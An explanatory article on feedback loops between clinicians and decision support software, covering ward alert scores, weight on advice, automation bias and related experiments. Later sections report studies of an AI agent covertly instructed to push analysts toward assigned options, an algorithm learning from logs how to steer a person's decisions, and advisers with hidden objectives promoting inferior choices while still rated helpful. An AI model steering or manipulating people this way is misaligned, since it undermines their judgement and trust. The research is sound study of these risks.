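# Feedback between people and algorithms in decision support systems

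## What a decision support system is and how feedback arises in it

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use these systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, banks use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and police forces use them to choose where to patrol. Some are simple enough for a nurse to calculate by hand, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which is still widely used in hospitals and adds up points for a patient's vital signs. Others are machine-learning models with a hundred inputs.

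A decision support system's advice influences what people decide, and their decisions in turn affect its later advice. When people treat a patient, order a test, write a note or refuse a loan, they change the data behind the software's next output. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes something that later becomes its input or training data. Where the loop is strong, the person and the algorithm are interdependent, so predicting how either will behave requires knowing how the other does.

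### Support and action

A decision support system needs a human to turn its output into action, whereas a decision-making system is connected to the machinery that carries out its decisions. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska drew this distinction at a 2023 panel on military AI, which Woodcock (2023) wrote up in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*.

In American hospitals, the line between supporting a decision and making it has legal weight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) allows supporting software to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but not to replace or direct the professional's judgment. To be exempt from regulation as a device, software must also work from ordinary medical information, not analyse medical images or continuous signals, and let the professional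 check the basis of a recommendation instead of relying mainly on it. An alert for deteriorating patients does not qualify. The FDA gives the example of software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements and warns staff, which it regulates as a device partly because someone who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Such an alert is close to the line but is still decision support in the ordinary sense, since a person decides what to do.

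The operator, such as a doctor, caseworker or analyst, receives the system's output and makes the decision. The affected person is whoever the decision is about, and often never sees the output. The developer is the company or hospital team that chose what the software should predict, picked the data, and decides when to revise the software.

### One patient on a ward

eCARTv5 is a hospital alert that Churpek, Carey and colleagues built to find ward patients at risk of deterioration (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). Its 97 inputs include age, vital signs, laboratory values, the time of day and items that nurses and respiratory therapists document. Each time staff record a new observation, the software recalculates a score from 0 to 100. Churpek and colleagues tested it at two thresholds, 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk.

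Suppose a 66-year-old man with pneumonia is on such a ward (he and his numbers are invented). At two in the morning a nurse counts 22 breaths a minute and enters the figure, and the software returns a score of 85 and sends no alert. At four his rate is 28 and he needs more oxygen. The nurse enters both changes, the score rises to 95, and the doctor on call gets a message. She examines him and can either send him to intensive care or keep him on the ward with a different antibiotic and closer observation. Either way, the staff now measure him more often, and each measurement triggers a new calculation. A day later, whether or not he has improved, the hospital's database holds his vital signs, the orders and a note of where he went.

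That record may one day help train a new model. For eCARTv5, deterioration means a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The man therefore counts as a true case if the doctor transferred him, but as a false alarm if she treated him successfully on the ward, even though he was equally ill at four o'clock either way. The development data contain about three transfers for every death, so most of what the model learned to predict is a decision by staff. Churpek and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that they could not tell expected transfers from unexpected ones.

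### Training, labels and accuracy

Training a model means adjusting it so that its predictions match the recorded outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. Each recorded outcome is called a label, here the death or transfer. Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5 on 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022, then tested it on other hospitals' patients.

One way to grade the result is by discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who go on to deteriorate above those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For example, if two of five patients deteriorate, there are six ways to pair a patient who deteriorates with one who doesn't. Suppose the two who deteriorate have scores of 97 and 60, and the other three have scores of 80, 40 and 20. The 97 is higher than all three of the other patients'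 scores, while the 60 is higher than the 40 and the 20 but lower than the 80. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. eCARTv5 scored 0.828 in its prospective test on 205,946 admissions. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) gives a range of 0.62 to 0.78 for the early warning scores that hospitals commonly use.

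Ranking is not everything. A model that halves every patient's predicted risk keeps exactly the same AUC and is badly wrong about each of them. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should deteriorate, and if 15 do, the model underpredicts. eCARTv5 was close at low scores and underpredicted at high ones. (Its 0-to-100 score is a rescaling and not a percentage. In the retrospective data only about 9 in 100 readings at or above 93 came before a death or transfer within the day, and about 14 in 100 at or above 97.)

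Both measures describe a model on a particular set of patients at a particular time. Drift is a change after deployment in the data or in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, the most important input to eCARTv5 is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours. If a ward goes from six counts a day to three, that figure becomes the highest of three numbers instead of six. Both the figure and the score will then tend to be lower, even if patients are no healthier. The validation data show something like this. One of the three health systems had more gaps in its breathing-rate records than the others, and the difference was larger in the later period. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of drift, including a new record template, a software update and a shift in the mix of cases.

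Even a model that does well on all of this may not help patients. Churpek and colleagues acknowledge that patients benefit only if the alert prompts staff to do something that helps and the deterioration is preventable.

### Where the loop closes

Engineers call a system closed-loop if its output returns to any of its components, and open-loop if it doesn't. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) applied these terms to decisions that draw on machine learning. They drew the decision process as a row of blocks, starting with a person drawn from a population. The person's real characteristics are reflected imperfectly in recorded features and, later, in an outcome. A model uses the features to make a prediction, a person or a machine uses the prediction to make a decision, and the features and outcome may be added to the data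 for the next round of training. The decision can affect five of these blocks, which gives five kinds of feedback loop.

A sampling loop changes which people the system gets data from. Speech assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, it receives data only from native speakers, and a model trained on that data works even worse for non-native speakers. An individual loop changes the person. A news recommender that promotes certain articles can shift a reader's opinions and therefore what they want to read next. A feature loop changes a person's recorded characteristics, but not necessarily their real ones. For example, when a lender approves a loan and the borrower repays it, the borrower's credit score goes up, and the next lender will see the higher score.

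In the model loop, decisions affect the training data. A hiring algorithm can learn how good a candidate was only if the company hired that candidate, and a lender finds out about repayment only from people who got a loan. This is the problem of selective labels. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result before anyone observes it. For example, a bank that sees a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues add that this closes a loop only if the outcome is used again, for instance to retrain the model. Until then, it is performative prediction, meaning a prediction that influenced its own result.

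Several loops can run at once, and lending can have all five. The ward alert has at least a feature loop, since an alert leads to more measurements. It also has an outcome loop if the hospital retrains the model on patients whose treatment the alert influenced.

Pagan and colleagues had automated decisions mainly in mind and mention the human decision-maker only in a footnote, but that footnote matters a good deal for decision support. In a fully automated system, the decision d depends only on the prediction ŷ, usually by a rule such as "d = 1 if ŷ is above a threshold". With a human operator, d also depends on the recorded features and on outside information z, which is whatever else the operator knows, such as how the man looked, what his wife said, and how many beds are free. The feedback loop therefore runs through a person, and its strength depends on how much the score changes that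 person's decisions. If the doctor ignored every alert, the alerts could not affect anything that reaches the model.

### Positive and negative feedback

In systems theory, a positive feedback loop amplifies the effect of an input and a negative one dampens it, whether the result is good or bad. People often take the words to mean good and bad, even in the research literature. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that calls it a "negative feedback loop" when prison cuts people off from finance and so leads to more reoffending. The process is harmful, but an engineer would call the loop positive because it amplifies itself.

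The ward has both positive and negative feedback. In the positive feedback, an alert leads staff to count the patient's breathing more often. Extra counts can raise the highest count but not lower it, so the score may go up again. The alert also leads to treatment, which slows the breathing and in time brings the score down. This is negative feedback, and it is the desired effect.

The sign of a feedback loop also doesn't determine whether the system settles down. Suppose someone overcorrects a forecast after each round by subtracting one and a half times the error. An error of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5, and shrinks toward zero. If they subtract two and a half times the error, 10 becomes −15, then 22.5, and the error grows without limit, even though every correction is in the right direction. Some loops don't fit either the positive or the negative label. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform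 with 1,000 users in two groups, in which people left if the recommender had nothing for them and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed near that level. The groups began at nearly equal size, so there was no initial imbalance to amplify. In another of their simulations, the recommender at first underestimated one group's interest, and feedback from users' clicks gradually corrected the estimate.

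### Hours, months and years

The speed of feedback varies widely. Within a single case, it takes minutes or hours. In the prospective test of eCARTv5, a typical stay lasted 65 hours and produced 74 observations, so the software could change its output in response to staff actions about once an hour.

Over months of use, the people change more than the system does. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a specialist in human-machine teaming on the panel that Woodcock reported on, compared an AI system to a new employee. When the employee does a job well, the boss trusts them a little more and checks their work a little less. Users may therefore respond differently to the same alert in June than they did in January, even if the software has not changed.

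The slowest loop comes from retraining, which means fitting a model again on data gathered since it was deployed. Churpek and colleagues developed an earlier version of their score, eCARTv2, in 2014, and hospitals used it. The training data for eCARTv5 run to 2022. If some of the hospitals that supplied the data were already using eCARTv2, the new model was trained partly on patients whose care the old one had influenced.

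Feedback loops can run much faster on consumer platforms. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which a recommender is trained on users' choices, its recommendations influence their next choices, and those choices are used to train it again. They call the general process, in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other, coevolution. It is hard to say who is in charge in such a process. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) applied the theory of supervisory control, which deals with people overseeing aircraft and industrial plant, and found that they could redraw the same diagram with either the user or the recommender as supervisor.

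It is uncertain how far this applies to hospitals. Pedreschi and colleagues concentrate on very large online platforms and say that tools for medical diagnosis do not yet have the same reach, though they could acquire it. Evidence is limited even for the platforms, because only a few studies analyse the loop itself and the data usually show what users chose but not what the platform had recommended. Outsiders also do not know how often companies retrain their models.

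### Is there really a loop?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that describing decision systems as loops does more harm than good. The metaphor comes from robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. They argue that decision systems have no such return path, because information comes from many places and nobody expects the decision to travel back to each source. They accept that a loop exists in interactive machine learning, where people correct a model as it learns, but they consider those systems nowhere near ready for serious decisions. Organisations instead deploy models that have already been trained.

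A fixed model cannot learn anything from the operator, so the last point is broadly right, but the model's output still changes when its inputs do. The pneumonia patient's score rose from 85 to 95 in two hours because his inputs changed, not the software, and it will fall for the same reason if the doctor's treatment works. Some of the inputs reflect the staff's own behaviour. The trial protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes an early warning system that uses patterns in nurses' documentation as a sign that they are watching a patient more closely. A nurse who charts more often because of an alert could in principle push the next score up.

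Language models show the same dependence in a different form. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 model configurations 61 published case records, with and without a clinician's reasoning attached. Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points. Some of that gain must come from the models repeating the expert's list, which already contained the right answer. The study also simulated only half of the loop, from the clinician to the output, but the output changed without any retraining. The objection holds best for a score that software computes once from facts that no later decision can alter, because then the loop closes only when someone retrains the model.

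Wilson and colleagues have the stronger argument about oversight, which is that the phrase "human in the loop" confuses being informed with having control. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" receives information, whereas a control loop gives someone the power to change what happens. Feedback in the engineering sense doesn't require anyone to be in control. A doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it still closes the loop, because her orders change the patient and the record, so her being in the loop doesn't show that she would catch an error. As Wilson and colleagues read European data protection law, certain rights to access and explanation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a person to the process may even owe less to the people affected.

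## How a recommendation changes a person's decision

To measure how far advice moves a person's estimate, psychologists use the weight on advice, w:

final = own + w × (advice − own)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of deteriorating overnight, and a decision support system estimates 50%. If she gives the system's estimate a weight of 0.4, she moves 40% of the way across the 20-point gap, to 38%. With a weight of 0 she would stay at 30%, and with a weight of 1 she would move to 50%.

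Those eight points change her decision only if they move her estimate across her threshold for sending a patient to intensive care. If she sends patients there when their risk is above 35%, the advice has changed her decision. Had her own estimate been 10%, the same advice and weight would have raised it to 26%, and the patient would have stayed on the ward. Advice can therefore shift every estimate a person makes but change only the decisions where the estimate was already near the threshold.

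To measure w, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. One method is to ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again, but giving the first estimate may change how people treat the advice. Another is to give different advice to different people at random and compare their decisions. This measures an average effect and reveals little about any one person, but it also works for yes-or-no choices, where a person can't move part of the way toward the advice.

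### How much weight advice deserves

The right weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If both are correct on average and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

w = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (advice error)²)

where "error" means the typical size of a miss, or more exactly its standard deviation. A doctor who typically misses by 20 points, with a system that misses by 10, should use a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. If she is the one who misses by 10 and the system by 20, the weight should be 0.2. In both cases her final estimates would typically miss by about 9 points.

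Now suppose she uses a weight of 0.4 with both systems. With the good system her typical miss is about 13 points, so she loses much of its benefit. With the bad one it is 10 points, the same as if she had no system. A fixed weight can be too low on Monday and too high on Tuesday, and her average over the week would still look quite moderate.

The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is often false. If the doctor and the software both relied on the same faulty blood-pressure reading, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right.

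### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. In the formula, w stays high when the advice is bad. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, where w stays low when the advice is good. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. How often people agree with a system is not enough to identify either one, because the right rate depends on how good the advice is. A doctor may be right to accept 95% of one system's recommendations and override half of another's.

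An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found automation bias in radiologists reading mammograms. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so the effect was smaller but still large. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and radiologists in a real clinic might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong this often.

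Radiologists can also give advice too little weight. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with a diagnostic tool that performed better than two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Seeing the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they often overrode its confident predictions. They also treated its predictions as if they were independent of their own readings, the error about shared evidence described above. Since a single profession can show both biases, a campaign to make radiologists trust AI more, or less, would reduce one bias and worsen the other.

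### Early experiments with risk scores

Much of the earlier evidence comes from risk scores in public services. Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a series of online experiments in which members of the public predicted whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), people who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. They could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. They also had a stronger tendency to raise their estimates in response to the score for Black defendants than for white ones. In the formula's terms, w depended on the defendant's race, so even an unbiased score could have led to biased decisions.

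A better estimate does not guarantee a better decision either. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment had 2,140 participants, who decided whether to release defendants or to approve government loans for home improvement. Seeing risk scores improved participants' predictions of risk but also changed how much risk mattered in their decisions. In the loan task, participants became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. In the pretrial task, the shift increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. The weight on advice measures only how a person's estimate moves, so it does not capture this effect. The participants were not judges or loan officers, who have training and face the consequences of their decisions, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

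In *Putting a Human in the Loop: Increasing Uptake, but Decreasing Accuracy of Automated Decision-Making* (2024), Sele and Chugunova tested a common argument for human oversight, that people will accept an algorithm more readily if they keep the last word. The 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person who was equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher if they could adjust its recommendation afterwards. But they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which is when an adjustment would have been most useful.

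In at least one study, however, experienced staff doing their own jobs were less likely to follow a recommendation when it was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which allegations of abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each call a risk score, but for a time a technical fault caused it to calculate some scores from wrong inputs. The researchers compared the scores workers saw with what the scores should have been. Workers' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it, and they were less likely to follow the wrong scores even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

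Those errors were not assigned at random, and the study covered only one agency, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. But unlike Green and Chen's participants, the workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had a chance to notice when a score didn't fit. The call and the records are the outside information z in Pagan and colleagues' footnote. I expect good overrides mostly where people have a lot of this information, although none of these studies varied it directly.

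### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

A system that works well for a while and then deteriorates is harder for an operator to deal with than one that is wrong on some calls, as in the child-welfare case, because the operator's earlier trust in it is now misplaced. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this deterioration with recordings of heart sounds. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation for each one. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, in which the recommendations were right for nine, six, five and then none. Before starting, participants learned that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

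Participants' accuracy with the system's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they relied on the system too little. They would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, about nine points more than they did. By the last block, they were relying on it too much. Every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they could have been right every time by overriding the system, but they still followed it 42% of the time.

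Participants would have done better without the system in the last three blocks. Half of them gave an answer before seeing each recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers stayed roughly level. From the second block on, final accuracy was lower than unaided accuracy. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline in the system's reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

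The confidence ratings may explain this. Participants became less confident in their unaided answers over successive blocks, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the system also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before doubting the system.

That may have been fairly sensible. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, believes the system is right 96% of the time, and thinks their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that only the system is right is 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24, and the probability that only she is right is 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. The odds are eight to one in favour of the system, so she should switch to its answer. The mistake is to keep believing the 96% figure once it is out of date. Participants could discover this only by noticing how often they disagreed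 with the system, because the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe has no step that reveals the correct answer.

The experiment exaggerates some aspects of a real failure and leaves out others. Real systems rarely go from 90% to zero in 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much of that block's result came from the mismatch. The blocks always came in the same order. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs, so they had very little z, but they also faced none of the time pressure and interruptions of a ward, which would probably make a failure harder to spot. The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results.

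### Does it help to judge first?

The study had some participants answer before seeing the recommendation, to test a popular remedy that researchers call a cognitive forcing technique. People who have already committed to an answer are expected to compare it with the advice rather than start from the advice and look for reasons to agree.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. Online, 199 people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away. People still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs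 that reduced this most.

Schlicker and colleagues also expected judging first to help, but did not find that it did. In the final block, where all the advice was wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. I wouldn't conclude that judging first is harmful, because with 24 people in each group and wide variation between them, the gap is less than two standard errors. But the result does make a large benefit in that block unlikely, and that is where the technique should have helped most.

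The two results can be reconciled because the studies differed in several ways. Buçinca and colleagues pooled several techniques and compared them with explanations, while Schlicker and colleagues changed only the order. The tasks and participants were also very different. Judging first ensures that people form their own opinion, but it doesn't help them decide when to stick to it, and someone who believes the system is 96% accurate has a good reason to defer to it. Judging first may still be worth doing for other reasons, such as maintaining diagnostic skill or recording what the doctor thought before seeing the software's recommendation.

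### Analysts whose agent took sides

All of these experiments had correct answers, so researchers could tell when people relied on advice too much. But many expert decisions have no correct answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far an AI agent would influence choices between two defensible options. The AI company Anthropic published their paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in October 2026.

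They gave 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the estimation of what an intervention caused, about an hour's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue an advisory programme. Its board would support the programme if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4%, but had not said what it meant by productivity. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out, the analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation:

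| Choice | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it on either side of the board's threshold.

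For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying anything, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A separate coin flip determined the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's side 86% of the time. The sides were random, so 50% would have meant no influence. The 86% overstates the effect because it includes people who would have picked that option anyway. The trial's main estimate is a flip rate of 72 percentage points, which is how much the agent's side changed the probability of choosing a given option. The two numbers are consistent, because if the agent decides 72% of choices and the other 28% are unaffected,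 half of those 28% will match the agent's side by chance, and 72 + 14 = 86. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report that is sensational in tone but detailed, gives a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points, so even the low end is a very large effect.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of the others, and the registered estimate of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so there was less to argue about. But their earlier choices had produced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned sides on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared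 with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's view of the programme and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the sides the agent had been assigned earlier.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify each choice without access to the conversation. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, but 77% repeated one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Their confidence was not a useful warning sign either. On a scale of 0 to 100, analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73, according to 凤凰网.

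The 15% figure shows that a reader of these justifications would usually be unable to tell where the reasons came from. Analysts who left out the agent were not necessarily denying its influence. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person can answer that truthfully with the reasons alone. Most participants also remembered their decisions accurately.

I would also hesitate to call this automation bias. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and often the analyst had no contrary view to abandon. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of choices the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts expressed a preference before the agent did in only 38 cases. In those cases, they switched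 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. This is better evidence of deference, but the sample is small.

The analysts also had reasons to rely on the agent. Another 11 people did the task without AI, and six of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The group without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. These 11 had apparently chosen to work without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, analysts are likely to trust an agent that prevents that many errors, even on questions where its opinion is no better than chance.

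The trial has clear limits. The researchers told the agent to argue for a side, and an ordinary agent may not argue so hard. The analysts worked on one task with synthetic data, in a field that was new to them, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. KIberblick reports that even an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If that is typical, many analysts who ask the same model for help may be pushed in the same direction, which is arguably worse than random pushes, since those would cancel out.

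### How far recommendations can steer a decision

The coin flips were used for research, but a developer could choose recommendations for their effect on the final decision. Xu and Dean began their analysis of this possibility in *Decision-Aid or Controller?* (2023) with a person whose response to advice follows a fixed rule. They asked when an algorithm could bring about any decision it was set to produce.

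The weight-on-advice formula is a simple case of such a rule. Rearranged, it gives the advice needed to reach a target:

advice = own + (target − own) / w

If the doctor's own estimate is 30% and she gives the system's estimate a weight of 0.4, the system must display 30 + 20/0.4, or 80%, to bring her to 50%. Because the system can only display probabilities from 0% to 100%, it can move her to any estimate between 18% and 58%, but no further. If her threshold for making a transfer is 35%, the system can therefore determine whether she makes one. With a weight of 0.1, the range would shrink to between 27% and 37%, which still includes her threshold.

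The system needs her own estimate and her weight w, but Xu and Dean show that under fairly general assumptions an algorithm can learn such parameters from past interactions, even if all of its past advice was honest. For example, suppose she would have given two patients the same estimate. The system's honest estimates are 40% for one and 60% for the other, because of a test result she hasn't seen, and her final estimates are 34% and 42%. A 20-point difference in advice produced an 8-point difference in her final estimates, so w is 0.4, which implies that her own estimate was 30%. An ordinary log of recommendations and decisions may therefore contain enough information to manipulate the people whose decisions it records.

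The weak point is the assumption that a person follows a fixed rule in responding to recommendations. A doctor who keeps seeing an 80% risk for patients who turn out fine will eventually give the predictions less weight. Xu and Dean therefore also considered a person who knows the algorithm's objective and adjusts for it. This makes the problem a version of the "cheap talk" game that the economists Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982, in which an informed party with its own interests can send any message without penalty.

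In the textbook example, the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The doctor wants her estimate to match it, and the algorithm's objective is an estimate 10 points higher. If she took its numbers at face value, it would add 10. Knowing this, she would subtract 10, so it would have to add 20, and precise numbers soon become useless. The most informative message the algorithm can credibly send is "below 30%" or "above 30%". She responds with the midpoints, 15% and 65%. When the true risk is exactly 30%, the algorithm's target is 40%, equally far from both, so either message serves its objective equally well. The low message serves it better when the risk is below 30%, and the high message when it is above. Once the gap between their aims reaches 25 points, no message is credible and she may as well ignore the system. Xu and Dean found the same general pattern in their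 model, where the algorithm can convey only an interval that contains the ideal decision.

That protection works only if people know that the adviser's aims differ from theirs. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when people don't know this. The 233 participants rated four options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One version of the adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same objective along with established influence tactics.

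The two misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful (87% and 79%, compared with 98% for the neutral one). A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would see that a misaligned adviser was somewhat less popular, but could easily miss that it was deliberately giving bad advice.

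## How skill, trust and habits change with repeated use

Most experiments on advice have people use a system for about an hour, but a doctor may work with the same alert system for years. In that time she may learn from it which signs matter, or she may stop looking for them because the system detects them. Her trust in it will also rise and fall with the cases she remembers.

### Teaching the doctor or helping the patient

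A system that chooses what information a person sees also affects what that person learns. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models this choice mathematically. The algorithm has accurate information about how strongly each medical test predicts a patient's risk, but it can only choose which tests the doctor sees. The doctor makes the prediction from her own, less accurate beliefs about the tests. Each time she uses a test, her belief about it moves closer to the truth.

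In the model, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent test results, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call a test's true weight a and the weight the doctor gives it h. If she doesn't see a result, she assumes it is average. Leaving aside any error in her baseline, her expected squared error is

error = sum of a² over the unseen tests + sum of (a − h)² over the seen tests

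A test is therefore worth showing only if (a − h)² is smaller than a². For a test with a positive weight, h must lie between 0 and 2a. If h is above 2a, she overrates the test so much that she is better off without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor sees two patients in turn and can order one test for each. A familiar test has a true weight of 0.5, and she knows it. A new test has a true weight of 0.8, but she gives it only 0.1. Using the new test once halves her error, from 0.7 to 0.35.

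| Tests ordered | Error, first patient | Error, second patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, then familiar | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| New, then new | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.11 |
| Familiar, then new | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.38 |
| New, then familiar | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.38 |

Ordering the new test for both patients gives the lowest total error, but the first patient gets a worse prediction than the familiar test would give so that the second can have a better one. That would be hard to defend in an emergency. The result also depends on how fast the doctor learns. If each use corrected only a tenth of her mistake, the new test would not lower the total error until the fourth patient.

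Switching tests is the worst plan in the table. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that at least one best plan shows the same set of tests every time. A test becomes more useful the more the doctor has used it, so any test worth teaching is worth teaching from the start. They also show that the best set becomes more informative as the designer puts more weight on future patients, or as the doctor learns faster.

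Showing people all the available information can lead to worse decisions than showing them less. In one example, a doctor badly overrates the most informative of three tests. Her error is 0.2525 if she sees all three, 0.14 if she sees none, and 0.0925 if she sees only the two she reads well. But if using a test once taught her its true weight, showing her all three would be better over three or more patients.

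The model makes two assumptions that often don't hold in real workplaces. The first is that the doctor learns how useful a test is by using it, though the model doesn't specify how she finds out. The second is that her belief about a test stays the same when she doesn't use it, so the model allows for missed chances to learn but not for loss of skill.

### Finding out who was right

People can hardly learn when to trust advice if they never discover whether it was correct, and most experiments don't tell them. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to those studies to see what chance the participants had to learn. The typical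 experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback on outcomes. (The heart-sound experiment described earlier had none either.)

Berger and colleagues measured the gain from teamwork in standard deviations, where zero means that the person and the AI together did as well as the better of the two alone. Studies without feedback averaged −0.17 and studies with it +0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its advice. Those studies showed a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that an explanation gives people something to check, but they need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to trust.

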